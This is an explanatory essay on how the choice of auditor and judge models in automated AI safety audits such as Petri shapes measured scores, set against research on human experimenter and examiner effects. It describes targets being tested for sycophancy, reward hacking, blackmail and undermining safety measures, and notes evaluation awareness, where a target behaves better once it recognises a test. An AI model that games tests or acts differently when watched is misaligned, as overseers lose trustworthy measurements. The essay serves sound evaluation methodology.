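# How the identity of an automated interrogator shapes measured model behavior

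## How one language model tests another

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers cannot reliably predict how a model will behave, so they test whether it will, for example, deceive or flatter a user or help with a crime. People used to write the test questions and read the answers themselves, but other language models now do much of this work. One model, the auditor, questions the model being tested, called the target. A third, the judge, reads the transcript of their conversation and scores the target's behavior.

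Researchers report the resulting score under the target's name alone, although it also depends on two other models. If a researcher replaces only the auditor, the score can change, and the size of that change is the auditor effect. The effect arises from what an auditor does, which is much more than reading out questions.

### Fixed questions and adaptive ones

The older kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed list of tasks that every model gets in the same wording. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, has 176 items in its public test set. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested each target model on all of them. The people who wrote the items influenced the results through their notion of what counts as harmful and how a harmful request sounds, but that influence was the same for every target.

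When test items come from a fixed list, the next item is the same even if the target wavers. An auditor reads each reply before it decides what to write, so two targets that start from the same opening soon end up in different conversations. Slater and colleagues treated each combination of auditor and target as a unit in their statistics, reasoning that the two models write the conversation together.

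Much of the appeal of an automated auditor is that it saves people work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in October 2025 that the behaviors worth checking had become too numerous and complex for people to test by hand. To test by hand whether a model will resort to blackmail, people have to invent a company, write its emails, set up some working software and read the results. An automated auditor invents the company and writes the emails during the test.

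The two kinds of test are not entirely separate, because a test that uses a fixed list needs no auditor but may still need a judge model. For example, Slater and colleagues used a benchmark that measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its original scoring program detected apologetic language but not whether the target had changed its answer, so they added a judge model.

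### One audit from start to finish

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is a leading open-source tool for such audits. *Petri Concepts*, a guide from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, describes the steps. Suppose, for example, that a researcher wants to know whether a coding assistant will approve a bad change to a program because a user pressures it.

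The audit begins with a seed instruction, a short brief in ordinary English. It might tell the auditor to play a developer at an online shop who wants to remove the upper limit on refunds, to sound rushed, and to see whether the assistant gives in. The researcher needs to write only this brief, and the auditor generates the shop's name, the code, the developer's temper and every later message.

The auditor first makes a plan. It then writes the system message, the standing instructions that the target reads before any user speaks. Here, the auditor uses it to tell the target that its job is to review code for the shop. The auditor also declares tools, which are functions the target can call, such as one to open the proposed change, one to run the shop's tests and one to approve the change. The tools are simulated, so when the target calls the testing tool, the auditor invents the results.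 Finally, the auditor writes the user's opening message and lets the target respond.

The target sees the system message, the tools and the conversation so far, but not the seed instruction or the plan. It opens the change, reads twenty lines of code that the auditor has just made up, and refuses to approve it, explaining that without the limit anyone with a staff login could refund any sum.

The auditor can now press on by having the developer write that the release goes out in ten minutes and that the manager has already agreed. Petri also lets the auditor roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try again. The discarded branch is no longer in the target's context, but it stays in the auditor's, so the auditor can use it to plan the next attempt. On the second attempt, the developer describes the deletion as a temporary fix for one angry customer, and this time the target approves.

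The exchange continues until the auditor ends it or reaches the turn limit. The default limit is 30, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's manual, but Slater and colleagues allowed 60. The judge then gets the whole transcript, with the messages numbered and the branches marked. It scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for each behavior on its list and gives a written reason that cites particular messages. Petri includes 38 ready-made behaviors. One judge might give the refund conversation a 6 for sycophancy, since the target held firm once and then gave way, while another might give it a 4.

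The judge also grades the quality of the audit itself, including whether the auditor staged a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, and how plausible the setup looked. Meridian Labs tells users to check these grades before trusting the others. In one of Slater and colleagues' sycophancy audits, the auditor wrote its tool commands as plain text, so the judges had no audit to review. The target still got the lowest possible score, which would normally indicate perfect behavior.

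### Where the practice came from

In an early and influential study, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a large DeepMind model. "Red teaming" means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model used only to spot offensive text) marked the answers. The question writer was also Gopher, and the classifier was a smaller version of it.

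The question writer produced half a million questions from a simple prompt, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each question that provoked one. One version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, a more than tenfold increase, although the chatbot had not changed. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of that version's questions, which mostly asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The same classifier supplied the reward and marked the answers, so some of the increase may have come from the question writer learning to draw replies that the classifier wrongly marked as offensive.

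Perez and colleagues also compared their questions with a set written by paid human adversaries. They found that 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simple prompt. They concluded that human and machine testers look for different failures and complement each other. A follow-up by Perez, Ringer and colleagues, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023), expanded the use of models for writing tests.

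In Petri, the interrogating model works more like an investigator than a question writer. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it ran the tool on 14 models with 111 seed instructions and conceded that using current AI systems as auditors put "some fundamental limits" on the tests. By the release of *Petri 2.0* (2026) in January, the collection had grown to 181 seeds. Anthropic now tested each target on every seed twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and three judges, each from a different developer, scored every transcript. This produced 1,086 scored readings per target, which the main charts average into one score per behavior.

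With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. The handover changed who maintains the software, but anyone who runs Petri still picks the auditor and the judge. The sample command in the Meridian Labs manual uses one Claude model to audit a small OpenAI model and another Claude model to judge the result.

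Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a test environment on Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Academic groups also use Petri to measure model behavior. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 was both auditor and judge in 1,500 audits of each version of GPT-4.1, so the auditor, the judge and the tested model all came from the same developer.

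Anthropic also runs a larger audit of its own, designed in much the same way. The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model) describes about 4,100 sessions per target, from about 2,100 scenarios. The auditors were the preceding model, Claude Mythos 5, and a helpful-only version of it, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Mythos 5 was also the judge. Anthropic ran this kind of audit again for Mythos 5.2 in November (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

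### What counts as the tester's identity

An interrogator's identity includes its model family, version, size and safety training, which tend to vary together. A family is the line of models that one developer trains and sells under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Grok. Each family has versions, and a version often comes in several sizes. Safety training can differ even within a version. For example, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 will write requests that Mythos 5 itself may refuse to write. A study that replaces Claude with Grok changes all of these properties at once, so it cannot show which one made the difference.

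The last component is who the target takes the auditor to be. In the refund audit that is a hurried developer, but the same auditor could have played a nervous trainee or the head of the company. In some scenarios in Anthropic's own audit, the auditor poses as another AI system and asks the target to help undermine a safety measure. A target may also see through the role and conclude that it is being tested. So the auditor and its apparent identity can each change without the other.

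The instructions and materials an auditor receives can matter as much as its identity. When Slater and colleagues gave one auditor extra reading about a related benchmark, one target's average score for reward hacking (cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution) rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10, although neither model had changed. Anyone comparing two auditors has to hold such conditions constant, but reasoning effort is hard to match. In the same experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned its targets at a medium reasoning setting and Grok 4.5 at a high one. These settings have no common scale, so a difference between the two auditors could come from the models or from how long each reasoned.

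### Where the tester enters the score

Audit scores are mainly used to compare target models. Anthropic cautions that the absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios and are often hard to interpret. An auditor that added one point to every target's score would therefore do little harm, because the targets would keep the same order. An auditor that added two points to one target's score and none to another's would distort the comparison. Statisticians would call this uneven effect an interaction between auditor and target, and it can arise at almost any stage of the refund audit.

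The auditor may never make the request it was meant to test, in which case the target looks as if it resisted. Playing a pushy developer is harmless enough, but if the seed instruction asks for a user who wants help with a computer virus, the auditor's own safety training may stop it from playing the part. Meridian Labs also warns that model providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests.

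An auditor model can also test a target badly, either by giving up after one refusal or by inventing code too clumsy to pass as real. These are separate problems, one of skill and one of believability. An unconvincing scenario can also lead to evaluation awareness, in which the target recognizes the test and perhaps behaves better because of it. The seed instruction determines how much the auditor has to make up. Anthropic found that vague seeds often led auditors to invent unrealistic details, and rewrote many of the seeds with more background.

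Even competent auditors write in different styles, and the target may respond to the style as well as to the request. When playing a hurried developer, one auditor model might write three curt lines, while another apologizes and explains the whole history of a refund limit. A target that gives way more easily to courtesy will look worse under the second auditor, and the reverse is true of one that gives way more easily to bluntness.

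An auditor and target trained on the same data may both treat a missing refund limit as a minor detail, in which case the auditor will not pursue it. Perez and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2022, writing that language models pick up biases from their training data and that these biases limit both the question writer and the classifier. They responded by generating hundreds of thousands of questions, hoping that even unlikely subjects would occasionally come up. An audit that takes dozens of turns and involves a whole fictional company requires far too many resources to repeat on that scale.

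The judge acts last and can undo careful work by the auditor. It must classify approval after a second, gentler request as either sycophancy or a fair response to new information, and models differ on such questions, as people do. Some judges also show self-preference, a tendency to score their own output higher than its quality warrants. When the judge and the target are the same model, or closely related models, that leniency inflates the target's score.

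## What research on human experimenters, interviewers and examiners found

Human testers also influence the results of their tests, and psychologists have studied how for more than a century. An experimenter who expects a certain result may help bring it about, an effect known as experimenter expectancy. Subjects may also guess what a study is about and act on the guess, whatever the experimenter expects. Examiners differ in how well they know a candidate and how strictly they mark. Survey researchers have a formula for how such differences affect the precision of a result, and it applies to any test that relies on a small number of testers.

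### Experimenters who expect a result

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof for audiences in Germany. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to people's movements. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, but less than one time in ten when the questioner did not. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. People bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when they straightened. Hans's trainer did not know that he was giving the horse a signal.

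In the 1960s the American psychologist Robert Rosenthal turned this into a research program. In an experiment published with Kermit Fode in 1963, he gave 12 psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain. Six students heard that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs came from poor stock. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) report in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* that the supposedly bright rats did better from the outset, while some of the "dull" ones would not leave the starting position. New Hampshire Public Radio (2018), which interviewed Rosenthal, reported that the "bright" rats did almost twice as well. In a questionnaire after the experiment, the students with "bright" rats said that they had handled their animals more, and more gently. That could explain why the rats learned faster, but the students already knew how their rats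 had done when they answered.

Rosenthal and Fode also had students show people photographs of strangers and ask how successful each stranger looked, on a scale from −10 to +10. Students who expected ratings of about +5 obtained an average of 4.05, and those who expected −5 obtained −0.95. However, each student held a single expectation and made no comparison between groups. This kind of bias shifts all of a tester's readings in one direction, so it cancels out when the same tester compares two groups. A tester can produce a false difference between the groups only if they expect something different from each and know who belongs to which.

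The psychologist Theodore Barber was the program's most persistent critic. He and his colleagues tried five times to reproduce the expectancy effect and failed. He then reviewed the published experiments with Maurice Silver, and they found many of them badly done. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (Bishop, 2019) summarizes one of their complaints as p-hacking, or trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. Barber also thought that some of the student experimenters might have recorded results wrongly or made them up. He and Silver accepted that expectancy effects exist but thought them much rarer and smaller than Rosenthal's early work implied. Bishop notes that researchers cite Rosenthal far more often than Barber.

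Rosenthal and Donald Rubin answered by pooling 345 expectancy studies, which gave an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations. *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* still uses that figure as its benchmark. With an effect that large, the average subject whose experimenter hoped for high scores would outscore about three quarters of the comparison group. But if Barber and Silver were right about the early experiments, the faults in those studies also affect the average, and 0.70 is too high. More recent evidence comes from outside psychology. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) found that studies whose experimenters knew which treatment each subject had received tended to report larger effects than blind studies, and that blind studies were uncommon. Expectancy is one likely reason for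 the larger effects, although careful researchers may also be more likely both to work blind and to avoid other errors.

A later experiment separated the effect of experimenters' expectations on subjects from their effect on the recorded results. It tested priming, the idea that exposure to a word or image can change people's behavior without their noticing. In a famous 1996 study, John Bargh and colleagues found that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the study with 120 students, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The experimenters had no particular expectations, and the task came in an envelope so that they could not see which version a student got. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor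 and the others took 6.39, so there was no sign of the effect.

Doyen and colleagues then recruited 10 new experimenters and 50 new participants. They spent an hour persuading half the experimenters that the words would slow people down, and the other half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters could see who had the old-age words, and they timed the walk with a stopwatch while the sensors timed it too.

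| Experimenters expected | Timed by | Old-age words (seconds) | Neutral words (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

When the experimenters expected slow walking, people who had read the old-age words actually walked more slowly. When they expected fast walking, the sensors found no difference between the groups, but the stopwatch times showed a clear speed-up that had not happened. So the experimenters' beliefs changed how some people walked and also distorted the measurement. In a model audit, the auditor would cause the first effect and the judge the second.

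Doyen and colleagues assigned expectations to experimenters, so the comparison is between two groups of only five experimenters. They checked whether participants who shared an experimenter resembled each other, found no significant sign of it, and treated all 50 participants as independent. With five participants per experimenter, such a check would often miss real resemblance.

Rosenthal's best-known study tested the idea in a school. In 1964 he and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, gave the children of a Californian elementary school an ordinary intelligence test under an invented name. They then told the teachers to expect unusual progress from certain pupils, about 20% of the school. They had picked these pupils at random. A year after the first test, the named children had gained more than the others, mostly in the first and second grades. Teachers also described the named children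 as happier and more curious. Among the remaining children, teachers gave less favorable descriptions of those who had gained more.

Rosenthal and Jacobson thought that tone of voice, facial expression and posture might have conveyed the teachers' expectations to the children, but they observed no lessons. Critics attacked the study's measurements and statistics for decades. In a 2005 review of the research that followed, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that teachers' expectations do influence pupils, usually by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and that the effects tend to fade rather than build up. They also argued that teachers' expectations predict how pupils will do mainly because they are accurate. A tester whose results match his expectations may likewise have simply been right. Rosenthal and Jacobson could rule out that explanation only because they had chosen the names at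 random.

### Subjects who guess the purpose

Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, wanted to know whether hypnotized people would obey orders that others refused. He needed a task that people would refuse without hypnosis, but he could not find one. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes taking away people's watches and giving them a stack of 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Orne then added a pile of cards with instructions to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and begin another. People still continued for hours. When he asked them about the task afterwards, they said it must have been something like a test of endurance.

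These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they led Orne to an influential idea. He argued that volunteers want a study to succeed, try to work out what the researcher hopes to show, and then help to show it. He called all the cues that could reveal the researcher's aim "demand characteristics". They include campus rumors, the recruitment notice, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, if a researcher gives the same test before and after a treatment, volunteers can see that the researcher expects a change.

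Demand characteristics differ from experimenter expectancy because they do not require the experimenter to believe anything. A printed form or a computer can reveal a study's purpose. The usual remedy for expectancy is to keep the experimenter from knowing who is in which group, but this does not remove cues in the materials.

Orne tested the idea on sensory deprivation, because researchers had reported that people became disturbed after hours without sights and sounds. He put people in a well-lit room for four hours with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, and deprived them only of company and a watch. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button within reach. A control group of ten spent the same four hours without the button and knew they were controls. Of 14 measures taken before and after, 13 differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted, six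 of them significantly at a lenient 10% threshold. With all the measures combined, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. Some of the effects that researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation may therefore have come from the panic button and what it implied.

Orne suspected that cues influence subjects most when they convey the study's purpose without being obvious. If people fully understand what the experimenter wants, he wrote, they may lean the other way to be honest. A study whose purpose is too obvious can therefore err in either direction, and a researcher who knows only that the subjects recognized the purpose cannot tell which way to correct the result.

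Orne did not think that anyone could remove demand characteristics, so he proposed ways to measure them. Researchers can ask people after the experiment what they thought it was about, starting with open questions and not accepting "I don't know." But neither the subject nor the researcher wants to find that the subject guessed, because the researcher would then have to discard that subject's data. Researchers can also describe the whole procedure to people who will never go through it and ask how they think they would behave. If their answers match the behavior of the real subjects, the cues alone could have produced the result. In his hypnosis research, Orne also had people who could not be hypnotized pretend that they were, and they deceived even trained hypnotists. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out that the hypnotized subjects were pretending too, though this does not prove that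 they were.

### Familiar examiners and strict ones

A tester who has no expectations about the result and gives no cues can still affect it. In 1986, Douglas and Lynn Fuchs, who study special education, pooled 22 controlled studies with 1,489 participants to compare examiners the participants knew with strangers. People scored 0.28 standard deviations higher with an examiner they knew, which would be about four points on an IQ scale. The advantage was larger for people from poorer families, on harder tests and when participants had known the examiner longer.

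In humans, the effect of the tester can depend on who is being tested. Poorer participants' scores drop more than richer participants' when the examiner is a stranger, so the gap between the two groups depends on who gives the test.

Not every study found an advantage. Orost (1972), in *Effects of Age and Familiarity of Examiner on Test Performance*, had nine examiners (three third-graders, three sixth-graders and three adults) test 108 girls, half of whom knew their examiner. Familiarity made no difference on any of three tests. However, a study with 54 girls in each group would be more likely to miss an effect of 0.28 than to detect it. Other interactions look fragile. *In the eye of the examinee* (2014), for example, reports that students' scores depended on a combination of their gender, the examiner's gender and how likable the examiner was. With 114 students and 22 examiners, each combination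 cannot have included many students.

Strictness is easier to study because two examiners can watch the same performance. Physicians in Britain who want to join the Royal Colleges of Physicians take a practical examination called PACES, in which they examine and talk to patients. Two examiners watch each encounter and mark it without conferring. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) analyzed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. Because examiners work with different partners on different occasions, a statistical technique called Rasch modeling could place all of them on one scale of strictness, including those who had never worked together.

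About 87% of the systematic variation in marks came from differences between candidates, 12% from the strictness of examiners and 1% from the difficulty of the tasks. Strictness had a modest effect on results. If the colleges had corrected every mark for it, 2.6% of candidates would have passed instead of failing and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing. One reason, according to the follow-up study *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, is that each candidate meets ten examiners, so no single strict examiner has much effect. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a 2008 study of a communication skills examination in which strictness mattered far more, accounting for 44% of the variation in scores, while students' ability accounted for only 10.3%.

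The PACES figures measure only marking. Both examiners saw the same patient and heard the same words, so anything one of them did to relax or unsettle a candidate affected both marks and did not appear as a difference between them. McManus and colleagues also could not estimate whether particular examiners were harsh on particular candidates. The equivalent in a model audit would be measuring overall differences between judges, with no way to measure the auditor's effect on the model.

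The researchers advised examiners not to try to correct their own strictness, because statisticians can correct for a constant bias but not for one that shifts as the examiner tries to compensate. Examiners' strictness was only fairly steady. Among examiners who had marked at least 200 candidates, strictness in earlier examinations correlated at 0.60 with strictness in later ones.

### What an interviewer does to a survey's precision

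Survey interviewers all ask the same questions, but one reads quickly, another accepts "don't know" without a follow-up, and a third seems to disapprove of certain answers. As a result, people with the same interviewer give slightly more similar answers than people with different interviewers. This is a long-standing problem in survey research, and an interviewing manual from NORC, an American survey organization, covered ways to measure how much interviewers vary, make their effects cancel out, and correct for those effects mathematically.

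The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. If the answers to a question have a total variance of σ², then ρ is the share of that variance that comes from differences between interviewers. The statistician Leslie Kish applied it to interviewers in a 1962 study of attitude surveys. Its effect on a survey follows in a few steps. Suppose that one interviewer conducts m interviews and averages the answers. The interviewer's own influence, with variance ρσ², is the same in every interview, so averaging does not reduce it. The rest of the variance, (1 − ρ)σ², shrinks in proportion to the number of interviews. The variance of the average is therefore

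ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the interviewer had no influence, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is because the interviews share an interviewer. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the number of independent interviews that would be equally informative.

A ρ of 0.02 means that interviewers account for 2% of the variance in answers. The table shows how even this small share affects a survey of 1,000 people.

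| Interviewers | Interviews each (m) | Design effect | Equivalent independent interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.18 | 847 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.98 | 505 |
| 2 | 500 | 10.98 | 91 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.98 | 48 |

With 50 interviews per interviewer, the survey loses about half of its information. If one interviewer conducts all 1,000 interviews, they provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. More interviews would hardly help, because at this ρ a single interviewer can supply the equivalent of at most 50 independent interviews (1/ρ). A second interviewer would double that limit.

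A researcher who has data from only one interviewer cannot detect that interviewer's influence. Suppose one interviewer questions 1,000 people and half answer yes. The textbook formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but with ρ at 0.02 the true margin is about 14. The interviewer's manner may have produced some of the yes answers, but it was present in every interview, so the researcher has nothing to compare it with. To estimate ρ, a researcher needs several interviewers and has to assign people to them at random. Otherwise, the effect of working in a wealthy district will look like the effect of the interviewer who works there. A 2017 review by Brady West and Annelies Blom showed that interviewers affect who agrees to take part and how answers are recorded, as well as what people say.

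### Scripts and conversations

Survey organizations have mostly dealt with interviewer effects by standardizing the interview. Interviewers read every question exactly as written and, if someone asks what a word means, give a reply like "whatever it means to you." The reasoning is that interviewers who all behave alike cannot cause differences in the answers.

Critics of standardized interviewing object that the same words can mean different things to different people. Someone who has bought a floor lamp may not know how to answer "Have you purchased any furniture?", because the answer depends on the survey's definition of furniture, which the interviewer has but is not allowed to read out. In 1997, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared standardized interviewing with conversational interviewing, in which interviewers can explain the question in their own words. Professional interviewers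 telephoned people who had been given fictional situations, so that the researchers knew the correct answers. In simple cases, both methods produced almost perfect answers. In complicated cases like the lamp, people answered correctly 28% of the time in standardized interviews and 87% of the time in conversational ones. The conversational interviews took much longer.

Defenders of scripts worried that interviewers who improvise would differ more from one another, which would raise ρ. West, Conrad and colleagues tested this in a national face-to-face survey and reported in 2018 that conversational interviewing improved the answers without raising ρ often or by much. This evidence favors conversational interviewing over scripts when questions are hard to interpret. But the interviewers in these studies had a fixed list of questions and official definitions, and they improvised only the explanations.

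A benchmark resembles a standardized interview, while an audit is freer than even a conversational interview because the auditor also makes up the questions. The reassuring result about conversational interviewers therefore may not apply to auditors, who have much more room to differ from one another.

### How far the comparison with models goes

The design effect formula also applies to automated auditors, because it requires only that many interviews share some influence. If ρ for auditors were 0.02, the 1,500 audits that GPT-5.5 conducted of each model version in *Alignment Forecasting* would estimate that version's behavior with auditors in general about as precisely as 48 audits by 48 different auditors. However, the 0.02 comes from surveys of people, and the value for auditor models could be much higher or lower. The calculation also concerns a target's absolute score. When one auditor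 compares two targets, its influence matters only to the extent that it affects them differently.

Models make the problem easier in some respects. Human examiners get tired, and candidates learn from one examiner what to expect from the next. Researchers can run a thousand copies of an auditor at once and reset the target before each conversation, so every auditor can question every target with nothing carried over from earlier conversations. The physicians who run PACES could never arrange this, so McManus and colleagues had to compare examiners indirectly, through their partners. When they used only two consecutive rounds of the examination, the examiners fell into 19 groups with no link between them. An auditor's bias should also be steadier than a physician's, as long as the model and its settings stay the same. But developers do replace their auditors with newer models, and scores from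 before and after the change are comparable only if the old and new auditors have some targets in common.

The problem is harder with few auditors. A survey may employ a hundred interviewers, whose quirks partly cancel out. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* comparison used two auditors, which is better than one but enough only to show that auditors differ and to give a very rough idea of how much. A thousand copies of one model count as one interviewer in the formula, because they all have the same quirks.

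Judges' strictness can be measured the same way as examiners', by having several judges score one transcript, just as two physicians mark one encounter. The 12% figure does not carry over to judges, and it varies widely even among human examiners, reaching 44% in the communication examination.

The idea that auditors pass on their expectations is still a hypothesis. An auditor is never blind in Rosenthal's sense, because its seed instruction tells it which behavior to look for. Slater and colleagues gave an auditor extra reading and showed that what an auditor has read can matter a great deal, but the reading may have taught it better methods rather than changed what it expected. Researchers could test the hypothesis by copying the design of Doyen and colleagues, telling half of the auditors that a target is likely to cheat and the other half that it is not. They would have an advantage over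 Pfungst, who had to look for tiny head movements, because an auditor sends a target only text and the transcript therefore contains every cue.

Orne's account of the helpful volunteer seems to fit language models well, since developers train them to work out what a user wants and provide it. A target might try to work out the purpose of a test for the same reason, and evaluation awareness would then be one form of sensitivity to demand characteristics. The human studies make this plausible but cannot establish it. Nor can researchers use them to reliably predict the direction of the effect, because Orne's subjects could lean either toward the expected result or away from it. His method of describing a procedure to people who will not go through it is easier to apply to models. Researchers can ask one copy of the target what a scenario seems to be for, then test another copy that has not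 been asked.

The parallel between familiar examiners and models with shared training is the weakest. Participants in the studies that Fuchs and Fuchs pooled knew their examiners from earlier meetings and were presumably more at ease with them. An auditor and a target from the same developer have no such history, but they may share habits of phrasing and criteria for what counts as a problem. Two people who went to the same medical school would be a closer comparison. The research on familiarity gives no basis for predicting whether such a target would look better or worse under a related auditor, which might overlook the target's faults or be especially good at finding them.

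## How much of a score comes from the auditor

An audit score has more sources than a survey answer, because the target, the auditor and the judge all contribute to it and can affect one another. Writing the score as a sum of separate contributions shows which ones cancel out when a researcher compares two targets. Several experiments that replaced only the auditor, or something close to an auditor, give an idea of how large these contributions are.

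### Breaking a score into parts

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, writes a benchmark score as a sum of contributions from the system under test, the question, the judge and the combinations of these. The same approach works for an audit. If every target faces the same scenarios, then

score = μ + T + A + J + TA + TJ + AJ + TAJ + e.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the refund audit |
|---|---|---|
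| μ | The average over all targets, auditors and judges | Coding assistants in general get a 4 for sycophancy |
| T | The target's own contribution | This assistant gives way more easily than most |
| A | The auditor's | This auditor writes pushier developers, so every assistant gives way more |
| J | The judge's | This judge marks every transcript harshly |
| TA | Target with auditor | This assistant gives way mainly to courtesy, and this auditor writes courteous developers |
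| TJ | Target with judge | This judge is lenient toward the way this assistant explains itself |
| AJ | Auditor with judge | This auditor likes to add a new excuse, and this judge accepts new excuses as a reason to approve |
| TAJ | All three together | The judge accepts the auditor's excuses, but only when this assistant repeats them |
| e | Chance | The same three models get a different score the next day |

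T, A and J are main effects, and each shifts every score involving a given model by the same amount. The terms with two or three letters are interactions, which apply only to a particular combination of models. All the terms are relative to the models in the study. If a researcher adds an unusually forceful auditor, μ rises and every other auditor's A falls, even though their conversations haven't changed. Researchers need repeated runs to distinguish TAJ from chance, which is why Anand had each judge score everything three times.

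Main effects can be very large. On a set of chat questions called MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score to differences between judges, at the study's default settings. A difference in overall strictness matters much less to someone who only wants to know which of two targets behaves better. When the same auditor and judge test both, subtracting one score from the other leaves

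(T₁ − T₂) + (TA₁ − TA₂) + (TJ₁ − TJ₂) + (TAJ₁ − TAJ₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

Subtracting one target's score from the other's cancels the average μ, the main effects A and J, and the combination AJ, because they are the same in both scores. The auditor-target interaction remains because it differs between the targets. A researcher who uses a single auditor cannot separate this interaction from the real difference between the targets.

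Running more audits does not help, because repetition averages out only the chance term. Anand measured the equivalent problem for judges, using 350,000 judgments. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, it approaches

σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(TJ)),

where σ² is the variance of each term. On MT-Bench this limit was 0.60 when Anand counted all nine judges in the study, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 with only the six current models. For audits with a single auditor, the variance of TA belongs in the denominator too. Anand's figures do not show how large it is, since the study had no auditors.

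### The same two targets under two auditors

Slater and colleagues tested whether extra reading helps an auditor, but their runs without extra reading also show how scores differ when only the auditor changes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited Grok 4.5 and a smaller open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each pairing of auditor and target ran 20 times, and the same three judges scored every transcript on a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

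| Behavior | Auditor | DeepSeek as target | Grok as target | DeepSeek minus Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 | 5.70 (4.67 to 6.68) | 3.35 (2.57 to 4.15) | 2.35 |
| Sycophancy | Grok | 7.40 (6.52 to 8.10) | 2.35 (1.65 to 3.20) | 5.05 |
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 | 1.68 (1.23 to 2.22) | 1.70 (1.07 to 2.62) | −0.02 |
| Reward hacking | Grok | 3.85 (2.80 to 4.90) | 4.78 (3.65 to 5.90) | −0.93 |

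When Grok replaced GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the gap between the two targets' sycophancy scores more than doubled. DeepSeek's score rose by 1.70 points and Grok's score as a target fell by 1.00, which widened the gap by 2.70. Because these changes nearly cancelled when averaged, the auditor's main effect was tiny, with the average score across both targets rising only from 4.5 to 4.9. A researcher who looked only at those averages would miss how much the choice of auditor affected each target's score.

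The published intervals imply a margin of about 1.7 points around the 2.7-point change in the gap, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise for DeepSeek is also probably real, but the fall for Grok could be chance. The true gap under the Grok auditor may be a little larger than the table shows, because one of the 20 DeepSeek runs was the failed audit with the plain-text tool commands, which scored 1 by default. Without that run, DeepSeek's average would be about 7.7 and the gap about 5.4.

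Reward hacking scores showed the opposite pattern, depending more on the auditor than on the target. Changing the auditor moved the average by about 2.6 points, while changing the target moved it by about 0.5, which is within the margin of error. The gap between targets changed by 0.9 points when the auditor changed, but the margin of error was about 1.8, so this is weak evidence about whether the auditor's effect depends on the target.

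The auditor's share is therefore hard to state as a single percentage, even for one pair of auditors. Of the variation among the four sycophancy averages, the target accounts for 88%, the auditor for 1% and the interaction for about 12%. For reward hacking, the auditor accounts for 94%, and the target and the interaction for about 3% each. The two cases used the same models and judges and differed only in the behavior under test.

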